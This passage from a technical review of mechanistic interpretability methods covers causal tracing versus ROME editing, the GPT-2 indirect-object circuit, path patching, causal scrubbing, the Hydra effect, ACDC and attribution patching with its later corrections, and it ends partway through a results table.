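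Meng and colleagues took these results as confirmation of their tracing findings. They tried edits at many layers and tokens, and edits at the subject's last token generalised best. Performance there peaked at layer 18, almost exactly where the feed-forward effects had peaked. They also edited attention weights at layer 33, near the late peak. After the attention edits, the model repeated the new fact when given the original prompt but failed on paraphrases.

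This comparison is between the average trace over many facts and the average success of many edits. The two could peak in the same layers even if the trace for an individual fact didn't help predict where to edit that fact. Meng and colleagues had also conjectured that any middle feed-forward layer could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit at layer 18 shows that the layer can hold the new fact, but not that it held the old one.

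### The test fact by fact

Hase and colleagues, then at Google and the University of North Carolina, traced individual facts in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They used 652 CounterFact prompts that the model completed correctly. Meng and colleagues' methods edited GPT-J within layers 4 to 9, but many of these facts had their strongest traces elsewhere, such as in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

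For each fact, Hase and colleagues restored the outputs of five neighbouring feed-forward layers at a time and measured the share of the lost probability this recovered. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers. They scored each edit by the rise in the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. If tracing identifies the right layer to edit, facts with a strong trace at a layer should be easier to rewrite there.

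Hase and colleagues found that edits were not more successful at layers where causal tracing showed a stronger effect. At layer 6, the layer usually edited in GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, the tracing effect explained 1.6 percent, and the two together explained 94.8 percent.

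ROME scored above 96 percent on average at every layer tested except the last, so nearly all of the 94.7 percent must come from the poor results at the last layer. There was little variation elsewhere for a trace to predict. The result still holds on a harder measure, paraphrased prompts, where the choice of layer explained 27.9 percent of the variation and adding the trace raised this to only 30.3 percent.

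Inserting a falsehood may be the wrong kind of edit to compare with a trace. Hase and colleagues tried four other editing tasks, some much closer to what tracing does. Their example prompt was "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". The last two columns show the percentage of variation explained.

| Task | Aim of the edit | Method | Layer alone | Layer and trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
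| Error injection | Answer "Sweden" | ROME | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| Tracing reversal | Give the answer from the noisy run | ROME | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | ROME | 85.7 | 85.8 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | ROME | 88.0 | 88.0 |
| Fact forcing | Answer "Spain" despite the noise | ROME | 42.2 | 42.5 |
| Fact forcing | Answer "Spain" despite the noise | Fine-tuning five layers | 63.4 | 66.6 |

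The largest gain with any of four editing methods, shown in the last row, is only 3.2 points. Fact forcing uses the same noisy input and target as tracing, so this is where one would most expect tracing and editing to agree. The pattern was similar in GPT-2 XL and on a second dataset. It also held for the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, which rules out the explanation that every edit hit some part of a fact spread across many layers.

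### Why tracing and editing disagree

Causal tracing may fail to predict editing success partly because it points to the wrong layers, but a flaw specific to this method is unlikely to be the full explanation. The layer where a trace peaks depends partly on how many layers the researcher restores at once. With a window of ten, a measurement centred on layer 5 restores about twice as many layers as one centred on layer 1, because the window runs off the edge of the model, so layer 5 tends to look more important. But Hase and colleagues got nearly identical results with windows of five and ten. They also located facts without noise, by setting clean activations to zero, and this failed to predict editing success too.

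A successful edit may also be weak evidence of where the original fact was stored. Suppose layer 5 contributes 4 to the logit for "Seattle", and an edit to layer 15 makes that layer contribute 10 to the logit for "Paris". The model now answers "Paris", though layer 5 still contributes 4 to "Seattle". Hase and colleagues suggested that ROME overrides facts in this way, writing, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

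They found their own suggestion puzzling, because later layers depend on getting the right information from earlier ones, and rearranging a transformer's layers does great damage. For the claim about rearranging, they cited a 2021 study of BERT by Sumu Zhao and colleagues. Meng and colleagues had cited the same study for the opposite claim, that layers can change places with little effect.

A later experiment supports the view that editing is a poor test of location. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tried to make Alpaca answer more truthfully by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. With a standard editing method, heads chosen by probing worked much better than random ones, which suggested that truthfulness was located in those heads. Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, and random heads often did just as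 well. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five worked as well as the 16 chosen by probing had with the standard method. Although this experiment edited attention heads to change truthfulness, its lesson that a strong enough edit can succeed in many places also applies to editing stored facts.

Researchers have also questioned whether such edits change a fact at all. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argued that a model taught a new capital for Canada should also name Canada when given that capital, and that an edit about toothache should extend to tooth pain. Edits made with ROME failed both tests. Niu, Liu and colleagues also found that the same editing methods could change grammatical choices, such as the one between "this" and "these", and concluded that feed-forward layers store patterns of word use that don't amount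 to knowledge. Meng and colleagues had already acknowledged that their edits work in only one direction, and suggested that the model stores the two directions separately. These failures are evidence against calling the edited pattern knowledge, but the edited layer may still have contributed to the original answer.

Finally, information can pass through part of the model without being stored there. The clean vector at layer 15 contains everything that earlier layers have added to the residual stream. A strong effect at that layer shows that enough information has arrived by then, but not which weights supplied it. Even a feed-forward layer may only transform information that an earlier layer looked up.

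Hase and colleagues believe that tracing shows where activations carry factual information during a run, but that where to intervene to change the model's output is a separate question. They credit tracing with drawing attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens, but they reject using the answer to one question to answer the other. If the questions differ, a successful edit doesn't support a claim about where a fact is stored, though a great many studies had used edits to support such claims.

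### Later accounts of factual recall

The mismatch prompted Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, to study how a fact reaches the output. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, they stopped the last position in the prompt from attending to chosen earlier words, in a few neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking the other words, which express the relation (such as "is owned by"), in earlier layers cut it by 35 to 45 percent. So information about the relation reaches the last position first, followed by information about the subject.

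They next used the logit lens on the subject's last token. By the upper layers, close to half of the 50 top-ranked tokens were words associated with the subject, such as "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor" for "Iron Man". Zeroing early feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 XL reduced the share of such words by about 88 percent, compared with less than 30 percent for attention outputs. This supports Meng and colleagues' claim that feed-forward layers add properties of the subject, though it locates much of this process in lower layers.

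The last step fits less well with the account of Meng and colleagues, in which attention copies the answer to the end of the prompt. Geva and colleagues found that in GPT-2 XL, an attention layer's output at that position had the final answer as its top token in 68.2 percent of cases. Yet at the subject's position, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average, so the heads were selecting it from many candidates. In 30.2 percent of these cases, the weights of at least one head linked the subject to the answer. Some factual associations therefore seem to lie in attention weights, which ROME does not edit.

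Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that has to process the subject before the model can answer. They tested 2,000 facts in each of two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. When they froze the subject's representation at about layer 5 in LLaMA or layer 8 in Qwen and reused it in all later layers, the model could usually still answer. They then tried to skip layers below that point by feeding them activations from a different subject.

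Most facts needed several layers, which is hard to reconcile with a fact being stored in a single layer. Qwen could skip at least one layer for 78.6 percent of facts, but LLaMA for only 33.1 percent, so "non-contiguous" in the paper's title describes Qwen better. When Hochman and colleagues extended the search to the top of the model, they found a second workable set of layers, usually longer and deeper, for about 80 percent of facts. They suggest that an edit succeeds when it changes a step the subject has to go through, wherever the fact is stored. They also caution that the models may never use these alternative routes in an ordinary run.

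Other evidence points to more compact mechanisms. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports individual neurons in early feed-forward layers that respond to one person or thing. Suppressing such a neuron stopped the model from recalling facts about that entity, and activating it was often enough to make the model recall them. The effect was clearest in Qwen2.5-7B and weaker and less consistent in the other six models. The paper describes these neurons as access points, so the two findings are compatible, since a single neuron may identify the subject while the facts about it are spread over many later layers.

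## Circuits, path patching and causal scrubbing, 2021 to 2023

Causal tracing doesn't show which earlier component supplied the information in an activation, or which later one depends on it. Many researchers who took up that question had no background in linguistics. They called their field mechanistic interpretability and wanted to reverse-engineer neural networks, much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program.

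Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, credit the term "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah. He and other researchers at OpenAI used it in a series of online articles about image networks, published from March 2020 to April 2021. Olah wanted to distinguish this work from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier and which were facing growing doubt. Some of the group then moved to Anthropic and began studying language models. Many people joined the field from outside language processing, or even outside machine learning, because they believed that language models posed an existential risk and that understanding the models better could reduce it.

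### Heads that share a stream

At Anthropic, Elhage and colleagues began with transformers that had at most two layers and no feed-forward parts. They described heads as "reading from" and "writing to" the residual stream. Each head uses only a small part of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads may use separate parts and not affect each other. A head may also read what another head wrote many layers earlier. Because reading and writing are both linear, multiplying one head's output weights by a later head's input weights shows how strongly the two are connected.

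An attention head uses the residual stream to compute a query at the current position, and a key and a value at that position and each earlier one. The match between the query and each key determines where the head attends, and the values determine what information it moves. An earlier head can therefore change a later head's queries or keys, which affects where the later head attends, or its values, which affects what it moves.

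Elhage and colleagues found pairs of heads connected in this way. In a text that contains "Maria Lopez" and later "Maria" again, a previous token head adds to the stream at "Lopez" the information that the preceding word was "Maria". At the second "Maria", an induction head's query matches this information, so the head attends to "Lopez" and raises the logit of "Lopez". The model therefore tends to predict that repeated text will continue as it did the first time.

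Researchers could learn a lot about such small models by studying their weights. This is much harder in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads with feed-forward layers in between, but researchers could use interventions to find the connections that matter for one task.

### Patching a single path

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), mostly at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, asked how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, which can be found with a simple rule that lists the names, drops the one that appears twice, and outputs the one that is left.

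The prompts came from 15 templates and 100 first names. Over 100,000 prompts, the model's logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the repeated one, equivalent to odds of about 35 to 1. The right name had the higher logit 99.3 percent of the time.

The corrupted prompts had the same template but three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Kate gave a drink to". No name is repeated, so the rule can't pick out an answer. Both prompts have the same grammar, so patching between them doesn't affect whatever makes the model predict that a name comes next.

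Wang and colleagues used a method they called path patching to measure how one head (the sender) affects chosen inputs of later components (the receivers), excluding effects that pass through other heads.

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on the corrupted one, and save all the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output replaced by its corrupted value. Freeze every other head at its original value, but recompute the feed-forward layers. Record the inputs that the receivers would get.
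3. Run the original prompt a last time, replace the receivers' inputs with the recorded ones, and recompute everything after them as usual.
4. Compare the logit difference with that of the ordinary run, and average the change over at least 200 pairs of prompts.

Freezing the other heads isolates one route, as holding h3 at its old value did in the earlier toy network. Meng and colleagues had used the same idea when they held feed-forward outputs at their corrupted values. Path patching let researchers test the route between any pair of heads in a similar way. But Wang and colleagues recomputed the feed-forward layers, so a path they counted as direct may run through some of them.

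### Working back from the answer

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, first taking the final residual stream as the receiver. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 stood out for raising the logit difference. (The first number is the layer and the second the head, both counted from zero.) These heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name they attend to, so the team called them name movers. To check that this copying was general, they took the stream at various names and multiplied it by each head's weights. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

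Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues guessed that these negative name movers keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

To find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John", Wang and colleagues used path patching with the name movers' queries as the receivers. This identified four heads in layers 7 and 8. When the team patched all four paths at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John". The team called the four heads S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the second clause. These heads attend mainly to the second "John", and could be passing on either the name itself or the position where it first appeared.

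To separate the two, the researchers copied the outputs of the S-inhibition heads from prompts that preserved or reversed each kind of information. They used ordinary activation patching and recomputed all later components. The table gives the resulting logit differences.

| Information about the name | Original position | Reversed position |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
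| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position information made "John" the model's more likely answer, while reversing the name information only halved the difference. The S-inhibition heads therefore work mostly by reducing the name movers' attention to a particular position in the sentence.

This pointer comes from heads active at the second "John". Some attend to the first "John", and others are induction heads that attend to the word after it. Copying these heads' outputs from prompts with altered positions produced at least 88 percent of the drop that the S-inhibition heads had produced, while copying from prompts with other names in the same positions produced less than 8 percent. Induction heads were known for predicting how repeated text continues, so finding their output used as a marker of position was surprising.

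The full circuit has 26 heads.

| Role | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Mark the word after the first "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Attend from the second "John" to the word after the first |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
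| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly matter when the name movers are missing |

The labels fit some heads better than others. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 have blurred attention patterns, and Wang and colleagues called them "fuzzy" members of their groups.

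### Three tests of the circuit

A plausible explanation involving 26 heads might still leave out much of what the model does, so Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by removing heads. They replaced each removed head's output with its average over corrupted prompts from the same template. An average over the original prompts would have preserved the information that a name is repeated, because every original prompt repeats one.

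A circuit is faithful if its average logit difference, measured with every other head removed, is close to the full model's. The full model's average was 3.56 and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, so the circuit reproduced 87 percent of the full model's logit difference.

Faithfulness alone is too easy to satisfy. If a model has two separate mechanisms and either is enough to give the right answer, a circuit with only one of them will look perfect. Completeness asks whether the circuit and the model still match after losing the same set of heads K:

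incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

In the example with two mechanisms, suppose K is the one the researcher found. Removing K leaves the circuit empty, and it fails, but the model still works through the other mechanism, so the score is high. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so the team sampled them. Random subsets and whole groups, such as all the name movers, gave low scores. But when the team built subsets one head at a time to maximize the score, it reached 3.09, almost as large as the model's full logit difference. The circuit is therefore missing something, but it was hard to tell what, because these subsets mixed heads from several groups.

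The minimality test measures whether each head is needed, if only after some other heads are removed. Every head passed, with an effect of at least 1 percent of the original logit difference. This is a low threshold, and the score ignores the direction of the effect. Removing head 9.6 after the other two name movers raised the circuit's logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, yet this counted as evidence that the head was needed.

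A smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model and so was more faithful than the full circuit. But it did much worse on completeness when the team removed random sets or whole groups of heads, so choosing between the circuits on faithfulness alone would have favored the worse explanation.

If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, as the circuit suggests, then repeating the right name as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues also tested this prediction. When they inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the second clause, the model predicted the wrong name over the right one 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. Inserting the same sentence about John had no such effect. They acknowledged that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

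The largest gap in the explanation is the feed-forward layers, which the team left running in every circuit test. Removing any one of them other than the first did little harm, but removing all except the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The 26 heads therefore account for how information moves between positions, but they can't do the task by themselves.

The circuit nevertheless became a standard example. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turned such criteria into formal statistical tests for six published circuits. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still used the task to study why GPT-2 small gets some prompts wrong. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 described the main groups of heads when asked, but wrongly credited the work to Anthropic.

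### Heads that take over

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers when they removed all three name movers to check whether they had missed any. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because other heads had changed their behavior. Several that had barely affected the output now strongly promoted "Mary", and one of the negative name movers, 10.7, had begun to help.

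Wang and colleagues kept the eight most influential of these heads that had no other role in the circuit. Four of them behave much like name movers in an ordinary run. The rest are more varied, including one that pays more attention to "John" and copies that name. They suspected that dropout had caused the compensation, since a model whose parts are randomly disabled during training might learn to build in backups.

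In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind language model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. They used 1,209 factual prompts from CounterFact and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they ablate the layer and let the rest of the model respond.

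For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablating a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. In one example, ablating the attention part of layer 18 made the attention part of layer 20 contribute much more. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Late feed-forward layers also contributed to the recovery. They normally lower the top answer's logit, and they lowered it less when an earlier layer had stopped raising it.

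Suppose an attention layer adds 4 to the right answer's logit, a later attention layer adds 1, and a feed-forward layer subtracts 3, for a total of 2. When the first layer is ablated, the later attention layer adds 2.5 and the feed-forward layer subtracts only 1.7, so the total is 0.8. The ablation lowers the logit by only 1.2, although the first layer had contributed 4. In the middle layers of the real model, these two changes together restored about 70 percent of what the ablation removed, as in this example.

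Ablation therefore understates how much such a layer contributes in an ordinary run. Path patching is less affected because it freezes the other heads, so they cannot respond to the change. This let Wang and colleagues find the name movers even though removing them had little effect. The direct effect measures what a component adds while the model is intact, and the total effect measures how well the model performs without it, so neither is the component's "true" importance.

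In early layers the mismatch is reversed. They add almost nothing directly to the answer, but ablating them does great damage because later layers build on their output.

McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers in one model, so they couldn't say which heads compensate or whether the same heads do so on other prompts. They also found the effect puzzling, since a model never loses a layer in normal use and so seems to gain nothing from being able to compensate. As one possible explanation, they conjectured that training occasionally breaks components by accident, which would favor models with backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) and *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) continued this research.

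### Testing a whole explanation at once

Wang and colleagues designed their tests for one circuit, but in 2022 Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* proposed a test for explanations in general. The researcher states which parts of the model matter and what information each one carries. The method then replaces every activation with one from another input wherever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference, and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

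For example, suppose a network receives three numbers and reports whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The proposed explanation is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part C is irrelevant. When the input is 5, 6, 7, the value of A can come from a run on 8, 0, 4, because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. B can likewise come from a run on 1, 9, 2, and C from a run on any input. The method makes all these swaps in the same run and applies the same reasoning to whatever feeds into A and B. If the explanation is right, the network should answer as well as before. Interchange interventions instead test predictions that a swap will change the output in a particular way.

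Redwood Research used the term "resampling ablation" for replacing an activation with its value on another, randomly chosen input, and preferred this to replacing it with zero or an average. The claim under test is usually that a component carries no information relevant to the task, but later layers may still depend on its output having a typical size and variation. A value from another input keeps these properties and removes only the connection to the current input. The results are noisy, though, and McGrath and colleagues found that the effect varied substantially across the 15 alternative prompts they used for each ablation.

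The team applied the method to induction heads in a two-layer model without feed-forward layers. The simple account, in which a previous-token head feeds an induction head, recovered only 35 percent of performance. They then revised the explanation so that the induction heads could match three consecutive tokens instead of one and use more of what the first layer computes about the current token. This version recovered 86 percent.

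A wrong explanation can still pass causal scrubbing if its omissions cancel out. Suppose one mechanism adds 3 to the right answer's logit, a second inhibits the first by subtracting 1, and a third adds 1. An explanation that names only the first mechanism predicts a total of 3, which is also the model's actual total. Redwood Research gave the negative name movers as a real case where leaving out an inhibiting component could make an explanation look better than it is.

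Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later wrote that the low scores had helped persuade the group to stop working on interpretability. He thought few others had adopted causal scrubbing partly because it was awkward to implement and made explanations look bad. He had come to doubt that anyone could produce very faithful explanations of models beyond toy size, and preferred to judge methods by whether they help with a practical task. Another commenter replied that the method had been used with some success on very small models, where an existing explanation of modular arithmetic had held up well.

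### Path patching in general

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023), also from Redwood Research, extended path patching from one sender and its receivers to any set of paths from input to output. The researcher lists the paths thought to matter, then feeds the model the original input along those paths and a different input along all the others. If the list is complete, the model's output should stay the same.

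To keep the paths apart, they write the network out so that every path has its own copy of the input. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the stream:

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Normally all four copies are equal to x. Let f₀ double its input and f₁ square its input. With x = 1, the output is 9 + 2 + 1 = 12. To test whether the path through both layers is unimportant, set only x₃ to the value from the other input, say 0. The output falls to 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. If every copy were 0, the output would be 0. The share of behaviour that the explanation accounts for is

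explained = 1 − (change with unimportant paths altered) / (change with all paths altered)

which here is 1 − 8/12, or about 33 percent. In practice, both changes are averages over many pairs of inputs.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues returned to induction heads in a similar two-layer model, this time on ordinary web text. They scored explanations on a scale where 0 means no better than ignoring the two induction heads.

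| Explanation | Explained (%) |
|---|---|
| Simple account of induction | 28.2 |
| Relevant tokens can also act through other first-layer heads | 48.6 |
| The heads can match up to three tokens | 55.2 |
| One head also copies earlier words without a match | 73.5 |

They found the last item by looking at the words that the explanation predicted badly, which were often names that had appeared earlier in the text. The percentages aren't comparable with those from causal scrubbing because the texts and measures differ, but both studies found that the textbook account of induction heads left out most of what these heads do.

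They also compared path patching with the random noise used in causal tracing. Given prompts of the form "The organization estimates that 40-", with various numbers before the hyphen, GPT-2 small continued with another number 88.1 percent of the time. Corrupting the input to head 5.6 with noise lowered this to 82.5 percent, while patching in the head's value for a different number left it at 88.0 percent. The head may help the model recognise that the prompt contains a number, which noise disrupts but a different number does not.

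A high score shows only that the chosen paths are sufficient. If five identical components decide an answer by majority vote, any three of them fully explain the answer, and the other two look irrelevant. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also warned that a result on one set of inputs may not hold on a wider set. They chose their paths largely by hand, which is slow. Researchers were already trying to automate the search.

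### One operation, several names

By 2023 researchers had at least four names for copying an activation from one run into another. "Interchange intervention" dates from 2020 and "causal tracing" from 2022. "Resampling ablation", soon shortened to "resample ablation", followed later that year. It usually means putting an activation from another input into an otherwise normal run, which is the reverse of causal tracing.

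The name "activation patching" was in use by late 2022. Wang and colleagues used it, "or simply patching", for experiments that replaced the whole outputs of attention heads, to distinguish them from path patching. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda also used the name in a guide to the field that year and credited the technique to Meng and colleagues. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues had applied the technique to neural networks two years earlier. In 2023 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied the name retroactively to the 2021 grammar experiments of Finlayson and colleagues.

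Saphra and Wiegreffe see this as part of a wider pattern. Until mid-2023, mechanistic researchers shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers, where many language-processing researchers never saw it. Popular tutorials started their account of the field's history in 2021 or 2022. Language-processing researchers complained publicly that known methods were being reinvented, and Belinkov wrote that one paper failed to engage with about five years of earlier work. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the mechanistic approach was new for image networks but directly continued existing work in language.

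The papers on patching connected their methods to earlier work on causal analysis. Wang and colleagues presented path patching as a generalisation of the mediation analysis of Vig and colleagues. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues showed that their measure matches an effect Pearl had defined for paths in a causal diagram, and compared their method with interchange interventions in some detail. McGrath and colleagues used the same causal definitions to explain why their two measures of importance disagreed.

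## Faster searches and new units of intervention, 2023 to 2026

Exact activation patching takes a separate run of the model for every component a researcher tests. This is practical for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, but the number of runs rises quickly with finer components or larger models. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 connections between the heads and feed-forward layers of GPT-2 small. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion possible neuron patches in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model, on a 1,024-token prompt, counting each neuron separately at every token. Careful researchers also repeat these runs over many pairs of prompts.

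### Pruning one connection at a time

Researchers had found the indirect object circuit through a long series of hand-chosen patching experiments. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated this part of the work with an algorithm called ACDC. The researcher supplies prompts that elicit a behaviour, corrupted prompts that don't, and a threshold τ. ACDC then works backwards from the output.

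1. Take the next component and list the connections that lead into it.
2. Replace what travels along one of these connections with its value from the corrupted run.
3. Measure how far the predictions now are from the full model's, using the KL divergence, which is 0 for two identical probability distributions and grows as they differ.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than τ, remove the connection for good. Otherwise, restore it.
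5. Test the next connection with all earlier removals still in place.

Suppose τ is 0.05 and the removals so far have produced a divergence of 0.10. If cutting the next connection raises the divergence to 0.12, ACDC removes that connection. If cutting the one after that raises the divergence from 0.12 to 0.20, ACDC keeps that connection.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on behaviours for which researchers had already identified a circuit. In one, GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. These connections covered all five types of component in the published circuit.

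However, ACDC's results depended on its settings. On two tiny transformers that researchers had built to run a known algorithm, it did badly when it replaced activations with corrupted ones but recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. On the indirect object task, it missed the negative name movers when set to preserve the logit difference, because removing them increases that difference, which ACDC counted as an improvement. When it used KL divergence instead, it found them only at very small thresholds.

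The published circuits are also an imperfect standard. The one for indirect objects has 1,041 connections in this form, and Conmy and colleagues thought such circuits probably include unnecessary connections and miss important ones. Finding a circuit also does not guarantee that one exists. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025), causal analyses are among the methods that can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

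ACDC saves the researcher's time more than the computer's, because it still needs a run for every connection it tests.

### Estimating every patch at once

While at Anthropic, Neel Nanda worked on a method that needs much less compute, which he published in 2023 in *Attribution Patching*. Attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch from the slope of the output measure.

Let f(a) be the output measure, such as the logit difference, when one activation has the value a and the rest of the input stays as it was. Patching changes a to a′, and the exact effect is f(a′) − f(a). If f were a straight line, the effect would equal the change in the activation times the slope:

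f(a′) − f(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∇f(a)

The gradient ∇f(a) lists the slope for each number in the activation. Training software already computes such gradients by working backwards through the network, and one backward pass gives them for every activation. The experiment therefore takes two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass, however many components there are.

Patching each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads at each token of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Nanda estimated that attribution patching takes as much compute as about four forward passes, since a backward pass takes roughly twice as much as a forward pass. Attribution patching is therefore about 30,000 times faster.

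The estimate can be badly wrong when f curves. If the output is y = h² and a patch changes h from 1 to 3, the output rises from 1 to 9, a change of 8. The slope at h = 1 is 2, so the estimate is (3 − 1) × 2 = 4, half the true effect. If h had started at 0, where the slope is 0, the estimate would have been 0 for any patch.

Nanda found that the method worked fairly well for small components, such as a head's output, and poorly for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. He recommended using it to explore, then testing its findings with exact patching or causal scrubbing. Exact patching soon exposes a false positive, but a researcher may never return to an important component that the estimate scored near zero.

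### Repairing the estimate

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied the estimate to connections and kept those with the largest scores, a method they called edge attribution patching. It matched hand-made circuits better than ACDC in two of three tasks, even though ACDC runs real patches. When they compared its scores with exact patching in a small model that completes Python documentation, the scores accounted for only 27 percent of the variation in the true effects (R² = 0.27) and were on average about twice as large as those effects. The method could therefore pick out much the same connections as a human had, but it estimated their individual effects poorly. Syed and colleagues got better results by using the estimate to prune the network first and then running ACDC on what was left.

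Hanna and colleagues addressed the problem of zero slopes with EAP-IG, which uses integrated gradients, an older technique for scoring input words. It averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. In the example of y = h², the average slope at 1, 1.4, 1.8, 2.2 and 2.6 is 3.6, which gives an estimate of 2 × 3.6 = 7.2. With more points, the estimate would approach 8. EAP-IG takes these steps between the embeddings of the two prompts rather than along each activation separately, so the same five blended inputs work for every connection. It also makes the KL divergence usable as a measure. On the unaltered prompt, that divergence is at its minimum of 0, so its slope is also 0 and the simple estimate would be 0 for every connection.

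They judged the results by faithfulness, because two circuits can share most of their components and still behave differently. The score was (m − b′)/(b − b′), where m is the circuit's performance and b and b′ are the full model's performance on clean and corrupted prompts. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, circuits from EAP-IG were at least as faithful as those from the simpler estimate, and on many they were more faithful. Circuits based on exact patching scores were sometimes more faithful than both. An appendix reports that EAP-IG, like the simpler estimate, does not closely approximate the exact scores, so its advantage comes from choosing a better set of connections.

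Kramár and colleagues looked for the components that attribution patching misses, and found two causes. One is attention that has saturated. When a single key varies, the weight a head gives that position follows an S-shaped curve in the match score s:

weight = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

At s = 6 the weight is 0.998 and the curve is almost flat, with a slope of about 0.0025. Patching s to −6 lowers the weight by 0.995, but the gradient-based estimate is a drop of only 0.03. The fix recomputes the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. In total, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

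The other cause is cancellation. If a component adds 10 to the output directly and takes away 9 through later layers, its true effect is 1. A 10 percent error in the 9 turns the estimate into 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, and the component drops far down the list. Kramár and colleagues repeated the estimate once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer so that the two effects could not cancel in the same way. They then averaged the absolute values of the results.

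They called the repaired method AtP* and used it as a filter, ranking all components by the estimate and then patching the top ones exactly. In Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the most important components with less computation than every alternative they tried, and the repairs mostly reduced the computation further. They also patched random groups of the remaining components to calculate how large an overlooked effect could be.

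A more recent correction adds the next term of the approximation. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write δ for a′ − a and H for the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope itself changes:

f(a′) − f(a) ≈ δ · ∇f(a) + ½ δᵀHδ

For y = h² the second derivative is 2, so the extra term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, and the corrected estimate is exactly 8. Computing the extra term takes one additional backward pass per component. For large patches, the method divides the change into several smaller steps and corrects each one. The table gives the error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of exact patching effects. A dash means a method required too much compute.

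| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
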